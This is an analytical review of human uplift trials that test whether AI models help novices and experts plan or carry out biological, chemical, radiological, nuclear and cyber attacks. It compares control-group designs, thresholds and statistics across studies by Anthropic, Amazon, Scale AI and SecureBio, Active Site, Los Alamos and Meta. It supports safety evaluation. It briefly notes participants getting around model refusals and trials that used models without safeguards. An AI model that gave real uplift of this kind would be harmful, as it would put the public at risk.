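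All participants in the Opus 4 trial, including those with Claude, made critical errors, so a score of 63 per cent represents partial credit for a plan that would have failed. Nobody in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials produced a convincing plan without critical failures either, although one staff member with Claude scored 91 per cent. Scores in those trials varied much more among people with the model (by about 20 points either side of the average) than among people without it (9 points), which would happen if some participants gained far more from Claude than others did. In the Opus 4 trial, the spread was 13 points in both groups.

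Anthropic judged the Opus 4 result against two limits. A ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger and released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

### How the control group's score changes the ratio

The control group averaged 25 per cent, so participants with Claude could not have reached a ratio of 5, however good the model was. Anthropic explains in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card that the limits came from an analysis of what a real-world trial would have to show. A fivefold increase is possible in such a trial if hardly anyone succeeds without the model. Anthropic then applied similar limits to marks on a written plan, which have a maximum.

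Anthropic also set a threshold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that did not depend on the control group's score. An average score of 80 per cent in the model group would have indicated dangerous capability. The Opus 4 card lists a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the ratio of 5. Participants could have reached this only if it also meant the model group's score rather than its gain over the control group, because a control average of 25 per cent leaves room for a gain of at most 75 points.

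Opus 4's ratio was close to the lower limit of 2.8, and whether it reached that limit depended heavily on the scores of a few control participants. If the control group had averaged 22.5 per cent instead of 25 and the model group had scored the same, the ratio would have been exactly 2.8. If the spread of 13 points is a standard deviation (the typical distance between one person's score and the average) and each group had nine people, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.7 to 3.7. The gain itself is unlikely to be due to chance, but the interval is too wide to tell whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8.

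The marking scheme also affects the ratio. After Deloitte updated its rubric, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. Anthropic does not explain the fall, but a more generous rubric could easily cause one. If both groups of outsiders had scored 10 points more, averaging 34 and 60 per cent, the difference would still have been 26 points but the ratio would have dropped to 1.8.

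In Anthropic's trials, PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gives the model groups' average scores and the ratios of those scores to the control groups' scores. Dividing the averages by the ratios gives the control scores.

| Trial | Time allowed | Web alone (calculated) | Web and Claude | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
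| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.97 |

Between the two trials, the difference between the model group's score and the control group's grew by almost half, but the ratio grew by only 8 per cent. The later control group had four days instead of two and did better, which Anthropic attributes to the extra time. Anthropic was right to use each trial's own control group, because the people with Opus 4.5 also had four days. Dividing their score by the earlier control score would have given 2.4, well above Anthropic's threshold of 2. The length of a trial can still affect whether a model crosses a threshold, because extra time that adds the same number of points to both groups' scores lowers the ratio.

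### The 2023 baseline

In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic measured success against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. It still used that baseline in April 2026, in the card for Claude Mythos Preview.

A fixed date stops the baseline from rising with every new model. Suppose each of five successive models makes people 1.3 times as effective as the one before. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor would find a ratio of 1.3 every time and might never become concerned, even though the fifth model would make people 3.7 times as effective as they were at the starting point.

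An internet-only arm is an imperfect stand-in for 2023. Its members use the current web, including papers and pages published since then, and Anthropic does not describe any way of hiding these from them. Newer material could help the control group and make the uplift over 2023 look smaller. But people in 2023 already had chatbots, which the control group doesn't, and this makes the arm somewhat weaker than the stated baseline. RAND and OpenAI tested models from that year and found no significant uplift, so excluding chatbots probably has a small effect, although OpenAI's result did not rule out a real gain among experts.

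Because the comparison is with the 2023 web, the ratio estimates how much AI as a whole has added since then. This is a sensible way to track the danger over time, but it does not measure the marginal risk of releasing one more model.

### The control arm in recent system cards

Few developers published trials of this kind in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI companies, lists one for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The comparison presumably covers only recent models, since it omits trials that OpenAI and Meta ran in 2024. It dates from July 2025, so it doesn't cover trials run in 2026.

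Anthropic kept an internet-only arm in one of the two human trials in its Claude Mythos Preview system card. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Anthropic assigned 6 people to the web alone, 10 to Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 to Mythos Preview. It also had Mythos Preview do the task five times without a human. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 failures and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also wrote significantly better protocols than the web-only group.

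The web-only group no longer affected the decision rule. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's threshold was either a ratio above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the model group. For Mythos Preview, it used only the failure count and lowered the limit to 1.8. The average of 4.3 failures would have met the old threshold but was well above the new one. Anthropic had warned that it might revise the thresholds, which it considered very conservative, and a protocol with four critical failures would still not work.

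A failure count avoids the instability of a ratio based on six control participants, but it doesn't measure how much the model helped. If people with only the web averaged one failure, a model group with the same average would meet the new threshold even though the model had added nothing.

In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic describes no control group, so to judge how much the model had improved each plan, expert graders had to guess how good it would have been without the model. They also judged whether each plan was likely to work. No plan did well on both counts.

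Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to question the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The comparison with the web therefore relied on the experts' judgement. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Several experts thought it helped most in the areas the user knew least about. One cautioned that people may simply be worse at noticing errors outside their own field, which could make judged uplift higher than measured uplift.

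### Amazon's three groups

Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased Amazon model in the chemical, biological, radiological (the use of radiation without a nuclear explosion) and nuclear domains. For the first three, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the field. The nuclear domain had no minimum. They excluded more skilled people partly because they thought existing expertise would inflate the measured effect. This reason is doubtful, since skilled people would raise the averages of both arms. Anthropic's virology trials measured uplift for biologists with PhDs by comparing two such arms.

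Each participant worked in one of three groups, which Gupta and colleagues tried to balance by experience with LLMs.

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Writes a plan with a search engine | Revises the plan with the model |
| Control only | Writes a plan with a search engine | Does not take part |
| Model only | Writes a plan with the model | Does not take part |

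Gupta and colleagues write that people without the model had a search engine "instead", which leaves it unclear whether people with the model could also search the web. If they could not, the study compares a model with a search engine, and a null result could mean that the two are about equally useful. A person with both might still do better than a person with only one.

The scoring was more lenient toward incomplete plans than OpenAI's. Experts rated each stage as if the earlier stages had succeeded, so an early mistake did not reduce the credit for later work. Gupta and colleagues also told them not to mark down plans written in brief bullet points if they included all the important steps. This reduces the advantage a model could give simply by producing longer text. The experts did not know which plans had involved the model, and facilitators removed remarks that would have revealed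 it.

### Creating a plan and revising one

Gupta and colleagues use the three groups to measure two kinds of uplift. "Generative uplift" is the model's help in creating a plan from nothing, which they measure by comparing the model-only group with everyone who used a search engine on the first day. "Revisionist uplift" is the model's help in improving an existing plan, which they measure by comparing the crossover group's revised plans with the same people's first versions.

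Amazon counted a gain as material if, in both comparisons, it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and met a size threshold of 10 per cent of the metric's range. A gain on one metric at one stage of the plan was enough. The significance test guards against chance results, and the size threshold excludes trivial differences that could be statistically significant in a large study.

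The revision comparison is flawed because no group revised its plans without the model. The crossover group had four more hours, a day's practice and a night to think, and any of these could have improved a plan. Suppose a plan scored 4 on the first day and 5.5 after revision with the model, but would have reached 5 with the search engine alone. The measured gain would be 1.5 points, of which the model contributed 0.5. Amazon could have separated the model's effect from that of the extra time and practice by bringing back the 178 people in the control-only groups for a second day of searching, which would have taken about 700 participant-hours.

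The published ratings suggest that the problem arises in practice. Experts in terrorism and security estimated how likely each model-assisted plan was to deliver its weapon. In the chemical domain, they gave the model-only group's plans an average of 17 per cent and the crossover group's revised plans 28 per cent. The figures were 21 and 29 per cent for biology, 21 and 28 per cent for the radiological domain, and 14 per cent for both groups in the nuclear domain. Both groups had used the model, so the higher ratings for revised plans may come from the extra time and the earlier draft. The comparisons are between different people and have no published margins of error, so they are only weak evidence.

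The flaw could produce a false alarm about revision, but its effect is limited because both comparisons must agree. The generative comparison gives both sides six hours, so the flaw does not affect it.

### Amazon's results by domain

Only the radiological domain showed material uplift. Gupta and colleagues also asked experts whether the model-assisted plans contained instruction as good as an expert's, and their answers followed a different pattern.

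| Domain | Crossover | Control only | Model only | Rated expert level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological domains had almost the same share of expert-level ratings, but only the radiological domain showed material uplift. Without a control group, the two results would have looked equally alarming. The expert-level test used only plans written or revised with the model, so it could not measure whether people with a search engine would have done as well.

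In the chemical domain, revision with the model improved the operational side of the plans by almost enough to count as material uplift. Extra time could explain this kind of result more easily than others. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that creating and revising a plan are different abilities. The missing group makes that conclusion less certain, because the second comparison measures more than revision with a model.

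In response to the radiological result, Amazon trained the model before release not to give the kinds of help that had caused the uplift, and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the changed model was below the thresholds in follow-up testing.

The groups in the paper's table add up to 531 participants, but the text gives 527. The paper also lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which add up to 78, but reports a total of 67. The figure of 67 would be correct if 11 people served on both the radiological and nuclear panels, which Gupta and colleagues indicate largely overlapped. Neither discrepancy is large enough to affect the findings.

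The errors in its account of earlier research are more misleading. The text wrongly states that OpenAI and Anthropic had used no control groups, which makes Amazon's use of one seem more unusual than it was. It also describes RAND's trial as a test of GPT-4, although the paper's table correctly lists the models as anonymous.

Amazon's null result in biology also contrasts with Anthropic's large gains on a similar task. Amazon's model may have been less helpful in biology than Claude. Amazon's participants also had six hours to create a plan, while Anthropic's had up to two days, and people may need more than six hours to question a model, check its answers and use them. Amazon's stricter decision rule is unlikely to explain the difference, because participants with Claude Opus 4 gained 38 points out of 100, nearly four times the gain that Amazon required, and that result would probably have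 survived a correction for multiple tests.

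## Trials scored against answer keys and laboratory results

In the plan-writing trials, experts graded each plan, and their marking methods affected the results. Other researchers have used scores that depend less on opinion. They mark answers right or wrong against a key fixed in advance, and pass or fail laboratory samples based on a measurement, so a longer or more fluent answer doesn't score higher.

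Scoring against answer keys and laboratory results creates problems for an internet-only arm. Answer keys require questions with settled answers, which the control group may be able to find online. All-or-nothing marking pushes weak participants towards zero, which makes ratios between the groups' scores unstable. In a laboratory, success also depends on manual skill and luck, so one group might find much better information than the other and still produce no more working samples. Researchers also have to choose the pass mark, and Hong and colleagues lowered it for one task after their laboratory trial had ended, although before they knew which participants had used a model.

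### The answer-key trial by Scale AI and SecureBio

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Most of the researchers worked at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The trial used eight sets of tasks, all done on a computer ("in silico"). People in the model arm could consult several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

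The trial combined two designs. In the first, ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, worked through 206 written and multiple-choice questions from six of the task sets over two months. Each person alternated between the arms, using models on one question and the web alone on the next. This within-person design suits an internet-only comparison because each participant's search skill affects both arms. However, something a participant learned from a model on one question could help with a later control question, which would make the models look less useful than they were. The results for these six sets also depend on the habits of only ten people.

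The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They worked on four long tasks that involved coding, and most did one task under one condition. This is a between-person design like those of RAND and OpenAI, so chance differences in search skill between the arms do not cancel out. Each task had 15 participants, or seven or eight per arm if the groups were about equal.

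Zhang and colleagues allowed the control group to use web search and other information sources. Participants had to avoid Google's AI summaries by switching to its "Web" tab, and the researchers relied on them to comply. The researchers logged every use of the models on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They thought cheating was unlikely because most people on the written tasks were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage and earned nothing extra for correct answers.

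The same pay arrangement gave participants little reason to persist. They recorded their best guess every half hour and could stop once they felt they had made no real progress since the last one. An attacker with a strong motive might have kept searching. On most task sets, the control group's scores barely changed over time, while the model group's usually rose. That could mean the web held nothing more that these novices could use, or that they had run out of ideas for what to search for.

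### What the odds ratio of 4.16 means

Access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times "more accurate", which misreads the odds ratio in the way described in the first section. Their adjusted success rates were about 5 per cent with the web alone and just over 17 per cent with the models, so people with the models gave about three and a half times as many correct answers, or about 12 more per hundred questions.

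The average hides large differences between tasks. The table gives four of the results, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Web alone | Web and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 |
| Coding task with the largest gain | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 |
| Long virology design task | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 |

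Some of the answer keys were available online, and a few participants found questions from two public tests, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted in full. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for Humanity's Last Exam early. For LAB-Bench, where the problem was smaller, they asked participants not to look at the answers. Any trial that gives people web access and scores them against a published key runs this risk, because a control participant who finds the key will appear to be very good at searching.

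The leak could also help explain why novices with the models outscored the best model working alone on Humanity's Last Exam, averaging 0.278 against its 0.211. Zhang and colleagues suggest that back-and-forth with a person adds particular value on less structured tasks. But this test also had the most serious leak, and coming across answers online would raise novices' scores too. On most other sets, the best model alone outscored novices who had its help (0.605 against 0.422 on LAB-Bench, for example), so participants were often not getting the best available answers from the models.

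### Novices and experts with the same web

Zhang and colleagues also report scores for experts who used the web without AI, which allows a comparison with novices that the plan-writing trials did not. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems in virology experiments, experts with the web alone scored 0.222, more than four times the novices' score of 0.051 under the same condition.

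Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and novices had up to 90. The extra time favours the novices, so it can't explain why they did worse. The question format seems to have been the same, since both groups had to select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. However, the experts' scores came from a separate exercise rather than a third arm of the trial, so small differences between the two groups' scores mean little.

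The format also makes low scores hard to interpret. The lists had between 4 and 10 statements. Someone guessing at random on each statement would get about 6 per cent of four-statement questions right, and about 0.1 per cent of ten-statement questions. Luck could therefore account for much of the control group's 5.1 per cent. A second measure gave credit for partly correct answers by counting how many selections a participant would need to change. The model group also did better on this measure at every checkpoint, so strict marking did not create the gap.

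Experts already know some answers, and they also know what to search for and which results to trust. The comparison can't separate these two advantages. Either way, the result weakens the argument that a model adds little whenever its information is already online, because the novices had access to whatever the experts could find and at least three times as long to find it.

The choice of control group also changes the size of the effect. Novices with the models scored 0.277 on the virology test, 5.4 times the score of novices with the web but only 1.25 times that of experts with the web. An attacker who could recruit a virologist would gain much less from a model than one who couldn't, at least on questions like these. On a similar test of molecular biology, experts with the web beat novices with the models, 0.325 to 0.253.

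### The task for which everyone had the key paper

The long virology design task was the only one of the eight sets on which the models made no significant difference. The researchers gave participants in both arms a published paper describing the task's underlying method. Participants had up to 13 hours and spent the first two studying the paper before working through the task's six parts. The control group averaged 0.582 and the model group 0.534.

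Zhang and colleagues think that supplying the paper explains the result. The control group no longer had to find the right source, so the task tested how well people could interpret a paper with or without AI. If this explanation is right, part of the gain on the other tasks came from models leading novices to the right source. A participant in an internet-only arm who could find such a paper unaided would then have much less to gain from a model.

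Some of the other results fit this explanation. The participants in this task came from the same technical group as those in three shorter coding tasks, for which Zhang and colleagues report no such supplied paper. The model group did significantly better on two of those tasks, and nobody in either arm scored on the third. A technical background alone therefore did not cancel the models' advantage. Still, the shorter tasks may have depended more on writing code, which the models could do directly.

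The task also had several problems that make the explanation less certain, most importantly that it had only 15 participants. If the model arm had eight people, the gap between the arms would have disappeared had one of them scored about 0.4 higher. The results also varied by part. The arms tied on the first, the model arm did better on the fourth, and the control arm did better on the second, third and fifth. These results are consistent with the models providing a substantial benefit or doing some harm.

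Refusals may have held the model group back on this task, although they seem to have been a minor obstacle across the whole trial, in which 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting around safeguards. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models on this task without a human, two refused most or all of the prompts. Participants who met the same refusals would have fallen back on the paper and the web, much as RAND's teams did with LLM A. The researchers also did not give the models the paper. Participants could presumably have pasted in passages, but those who only asked a question might have received advice based on sources other than the paper.

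The instructions for human participants accidentally left out a section that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in the final part, so Zhang and colleagues marked people on the remaining seven. Both arms received the same faulty instructions, so the mistake affects the comparison between the two arms much less than the comparison between people and models working alone.

The supplied-paper explanation is also in some tension with another of the trial's findings. Zhang and colleagues used AI to label what participants wrote about their work. Access to models increased the share of responses that described correcting a major error by an estimated 37 percentage points, and the share that listed resources by 16 points. They concluded that correcting errors might explain the gains better than gathering information does. But people can make errors even with a paper in front of them,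 so a model that mainly caught errors should also have helped on this task.

The labels are too uncertain to settle the question. The 95 per cent interval for error correction runs from about 6 to 67 points. The same process attached the label "LLM refusal" to 22 per cent of the control group, which was not given an LLM. Perhaps some control participants broke the rules, but it seems at least as likely that the label was poorly defined or badly applied.

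The supplied paper plausibly explains the null result, but the trial had only one task and no group that attempted it without the paper. The finding is therefore better treated as a hypothesis about search than as a measurement of how much search contributes to uplift.

### How the eight-week laboratory trial worked

The trial by Hong and colleagues, whom the research organisation Active Site employed or worked with, assessed physical samples instead of answers on a screen. Each of its 153 novices could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and quantifying RNA. The middle three made up the main outcome, which was designed to resemble the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials for the different tasks did not fit together into anything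 dangerous.

Participants received safety training but no technical instruction. Staff told them what to achieve, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The control group therefore had to search for methods, unlike the people in the supplied-paper task. Participants did not have to find suppliers or set up a laboratory, so the trial does not measure whether the web or a model helps with those steps.

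Hong and colleagues set out the control group's access in more detail than RAND or OpenAI had.

| Rule | Resources |
|---|---|
| Allowed | Search engines, image search, YouTube, Wikipedia, suppliers' websites, research databases, preprints, online courses and textbooks |
| Reading only | Question-and-answer sites, forums and social media |
| Not allowed | AI models, AI search summaries, chat rooms, messaging apps and email |

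The model arm had the same web access and could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the extra filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. Neither group could study the tasks outside the sessions. The rules mention open-access databases and textbooks but not journal subscriptions. As in OpenAI's trial, only people in the model arm could ask new questions, and they could ask only an AI. A later section covers what real attackers can get from forums, videos and journals.

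Every participant took a four-hour course on using LLMs before random assignment. Both arms therefore had the same training, but it was of little use to the control group. Hong and colleagues describe no matching course on searching the web.

The scoring was unusually well protected against bias. Participants submitted samples under coded identities, two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected them, and the staff who measured them received samples from both arms mixed together. The staff also had no writing style to go by, whereas a judge reading a plan might guess from its style that an AI had helped write it.

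### What Hong and colleagues found

The models brought no benefit on the main outcome, but results varied across the individual tasks. The table also includes the success rates that the researchers assumed for the control group when planning the trial. Several of the observed rates were calculated from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | Web alone, assumed | Web alone, observed | Web and models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
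|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | none given | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | none given | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All of the middle three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

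On the main outcome, the control group succeeded about a third as often as the planners had assumed. They had expected success rates of 18.8 per cent with the web and 40.4 per cent with the models. In a companion study, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12.0 and 27.0 per cent, also too high for both arms. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result is therefore good evidence against the very large effect the planners expected, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

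Growing cells was the only advanced task on which many people succeeded. More than half of the control group, who were novices, learned to do it with only the web, practice and time. Hong and colleagues write that they had expected the group to do much worse, because people usually learn sterile technique and the visual assessment of cells from a mentor. However, their planning simulation had assumed a success rate of 53 per cent, almost exactly what they observed.

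The models seem to have helped with this task, although the gain narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). The 95 per cent interval for the gain ran from 1.8 percentage points worse to 28.1 points better. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7 per cent succeeded with the models and 62.5 per cent without them, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This second comparison needs some caution, because people attended after they were randomly assigned, and their attendance may have depended on how well they were doing. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

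The result for speed may be more informative. Many people using only the web eventually grew their cells too, but averaged over the length of the trial, people in the model arm finished about six days sooner. The typical successful participant in the model arm needed three attempts, compared with four in the web arm.

The models were less useful for assembling DNA. They often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but did not identify the correct ones more often. DNA assembly was the only individual task on which the control group had the higher success rate, although the difference could have been due to chance.

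### The pooled estimate

After seeing how few people had finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined all five in one statistical analysis. It accounted for some participants being more able than others across all the tasks, and used results from the other tasks to help estimate effects on those with few successes. For a new task of the same general kind, they predicted that the success rate with models would be 1.42 times the rate with the web alone (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability that the models would help.

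The analysis uses the data more fully than separate tests do, but the researchers devised it after the fact, and its prediction assumes that the new task would resemble these five. The upper limit of 2.62, perhaps its most useful part, suggests that large multiples were unlikely for physical tasks of this kind with the models of mid-2025.

Participants with models also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of these, a larger share of the model arm than of the control arm reached the step. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability of a benefit between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

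The answer-key trial by Zhang and colleagues used models from about the same time as the laboratory trial but found a much larger effect. Its success rate rose by a factor of about 3.5, which is above the upper limit of the laboratory estimate. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions, which experts write in technical language, may overstate what a novice can get from a model. That can't be the whole explanation, because novices in the answer-key trial made large gains on such questions.

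A second reason may be that laboratory work gives the control group feedback. When cells die, participants know something went wrong and can search again. Participants in the answer-key trial got no such feedback, and those with only the web were often confident in wrong answers. Even when they reported complete confidence, their average score was only about 0.35. An internet-only arm may therefore do better in a trial that lets people test what they have read than in one that asks for a single answer. The need for hand skills, which neither a search engine nor a chatbot can supply, would also narrow the gap between the arms.

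### AI use and YouTube in the control arm

Contamination was probably too rare to explain the null result. Four control participants admitted using AI, two of them once and two occasionally. Another 65 said they never had, and seven gave no answer. If all seven had used AI, the total would have been 11 of 76, or 14 per cent. These figures depend on participants answering honestly, but the trial's technical barriers would also have made cheating harder.

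In exit surveys, participants in both arms named YouTube as a helpful resource more often than any single AI model. This comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because participants in the model arm could split their answers among three companies' products, while YouTube had no close rival. Participants in that arm also spent more time with the models than on any single website. Still, video plausibly helps with work such as handling cells, where a person needs to see the movement or what a healthy sample looks like. Limiting the control arm to text would have weakened it and probably made the same models appear more useful.

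Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without models became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that it did. A survey of the control group would have overestimated how much the models helped.

### The subgroup tests

Hong and colleagues checked whether the models helped some kinds of people more than others, but only for the task of growing cells, since too few people succeeded at the later tasks. For each characteristic, they estimated how much the odds of success changed when a person's score was one standard deviation higher, and compared this figure between the arms. If the models helped everyone equally, the ratio of the two figures would be 1. A ratio below 1 would mean that people with high scores gained less from the models.

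| Characteristic | Odds ratio, web alone | Odds ratio, web and models | Ratio of the two (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 1.95 | 1.84 | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) |
| Earlier biology experience | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) |
| Earlier experience with LLMs | 1.35 | 0.78 | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) |
| Number of YouTube searches | 1.62 | 1.08 | 0.66 (0.27 to 1.65) |

Nonverbal reasoning, measured by a standard test of completing visual patterns, was the only characteristic that clearly predicted success. Across both arms, participants who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly twice the odds of growing the cells successfully. The association was statistically significant in the control arm (p = 0.02) but not in the model arm (p = 0.075). However, the two odds ratios were almost identical, and a direct test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.90, so these results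 don't show that AI makes reasoning ability less important.

None of the other differences was significant either. All four ratios are below 1, as one would expect if the models helped weaker participants more, but every interval includes 1 and most are very wide. For nonverbal reasoning, the data are compatible with the models either more than halving the importance of this ability or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues correctly report that they found no group with a substantially different effect, but this is much weaker than showing that the effect is the same for everyone. A later section explains why trials of this size can rarely distinguish a uniform effect from one that varies between groups.

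None of these characteristics measures search skill. The closest is the number of YouTube searches, which was associated with higher odds of success in the control arm (odds ratio 1.62, p = 0.057) but had almost no association with success in the model arm. But people might search often because they are diligent, interested or stuck. The researchers also counted the searches during the trial, when access to a model could already have changed how much people used YouTube.

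The control group averaged 115.5 on the reasoning test and the model group averaged 114.4, on a scale where the general average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They were new to laboratory work but probably better than most people at learning from what they found online.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller laboratory study shows how easily a control arm can stop being internet-only. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, describes a pilot with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. Five had web access, and the other five had web access and OpenAI's o1 model. Each participant had two attempts at a three-day procedure for making bacteria produce a harmless protein. The researchers checked the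 final samples with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass.

| Outcome | Web alone | Web and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Instrument confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

These figures come from the record of individual participants. That record lists two control participants who succeeded on the second attempt, but the accompanying text lists only one. Readers can infer almost nothing about the size of the effect from groups this small. If the model made no difference, the model group would still be at least two people ahead on the first attempt about 26 per cent of the time, and at least one person ahead after two attempts half the time.

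The larger problem is that an expert gave brief guidance to participants who got stuck, so that each could complete as much of the procedure as possible. In the model group, this might mean help with writing another prompt. In the control group, people who had run out of ideas on the web got expert help, which an internet-only arm is supposed to exclude. Such help could easily make the arms look more alike. The researchers acknowledged that, because of it, the control group's success should not be taken at face value.

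They made the useful but debatable argument that a good task is one almost nobody in the control group can complete, because otherwise a model has little room to show any benefit. They suggested making tasks this hard with short time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples. But the group with the model may fail such a task too, as the trial by Hong and colleagues shows. There is also a risk of bias if researchers add an obstacle because people with only the web will find it hard to diagnose, since they are then building the task around what the trial is meant to test.

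Only two entries in Amazon's table of earlier research, the pilot and the study by Zhang and colleagues, did not specify what the comparison group could use. In both studies, that group used the web without AI. All nine studies in the table with a comparison group therefore had an internet-only arm, although the one at Los Alamos also had some human help.

### The AI Security Institute's comparison

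The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also compared novices who used models with novices who used only the internet. Those with models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, Transformer's news article about the institute's first report on trends in AI.

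A ratio of five is hard to interpret without knowing the control group's success rate and how success was measured. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that in late 2024 models first generated experimental protocols that assessors judged accurate, and that laboratory work has since shown that such protocols are feasible. This claim is about the models' output, and is narrower than Transformer's statement that AISI tested the capability in a real laboratory, which might suggest that the novices carried out the work themselves.

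The comparison therefore seems to be between the plan-writing trials and Hong and colleagues' trial. A laboratory check can show whether written instructions work, and is better evidence of this than an expert's opinion, but it doesn't show whether the novice who wrote them could have carried them out. A large gain in writing protocols is compatible with the much smaller gains in the eight-week trial, where participants with models often started sooner and got further but rarely finished the hardest tasks.

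## Cyber trials with human participants

Researchers can test whether AI helps people carry out cyber attacks by having participants attack a practice computer, then checking its records to see how far they got. They don't need a judge to rate a plan or a laboratory to test a sample. Human trials of cyber misuse are still much rarer than trials of biological misuse. Of the two main cyber trials, only Meta's clearly included a period when participants could use only the web.

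### Meta's study of Llama 3

Meta ran its study in 2024 with Llama 3 405B, which later systems have long overtaken. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* summarises the study in a paragraph, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) gives the full design. Of 141 Meta employees who volunteered, 62 completed the study. Half were experts, who had a relevant certificate or experience of professional security testing or hacking competitions. The other 31 counted as novices, though Meta accepted only people who could already use a Linux command line.

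Each person spent an hour trying to take control of a practice computer using a search engine. They then spent an hour on a different computer with a search engine and an unrestricted version of Llama 3. Both targets came from Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises, and most of its users had rated them in the easiest three of ten categories. Meta divided each attack into four phases: finding what was running on the target, identifying a possible weakness, getting in, and gaining full control. Participants timed themselves, and the study lead corrected their reports against the commands they had typed.

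| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed, web alone | 32 | Not given |
| Phases completed, web and model | 39 (22% more) | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved per comparable phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value for phase completion | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Felt they learned faster or more efficiently | 22 of 31 | 17 of 31 |

The novices' seven extra phases average 0.23 per person, out of a possible four. No novice gained full control of a target in either hour. The time savings cover only people who completed the same phase in both hours, so they exclude anyone who got stuck in either hour. People's opinions of the model were a poor guide to the time they saved, with correlations below 0.2.

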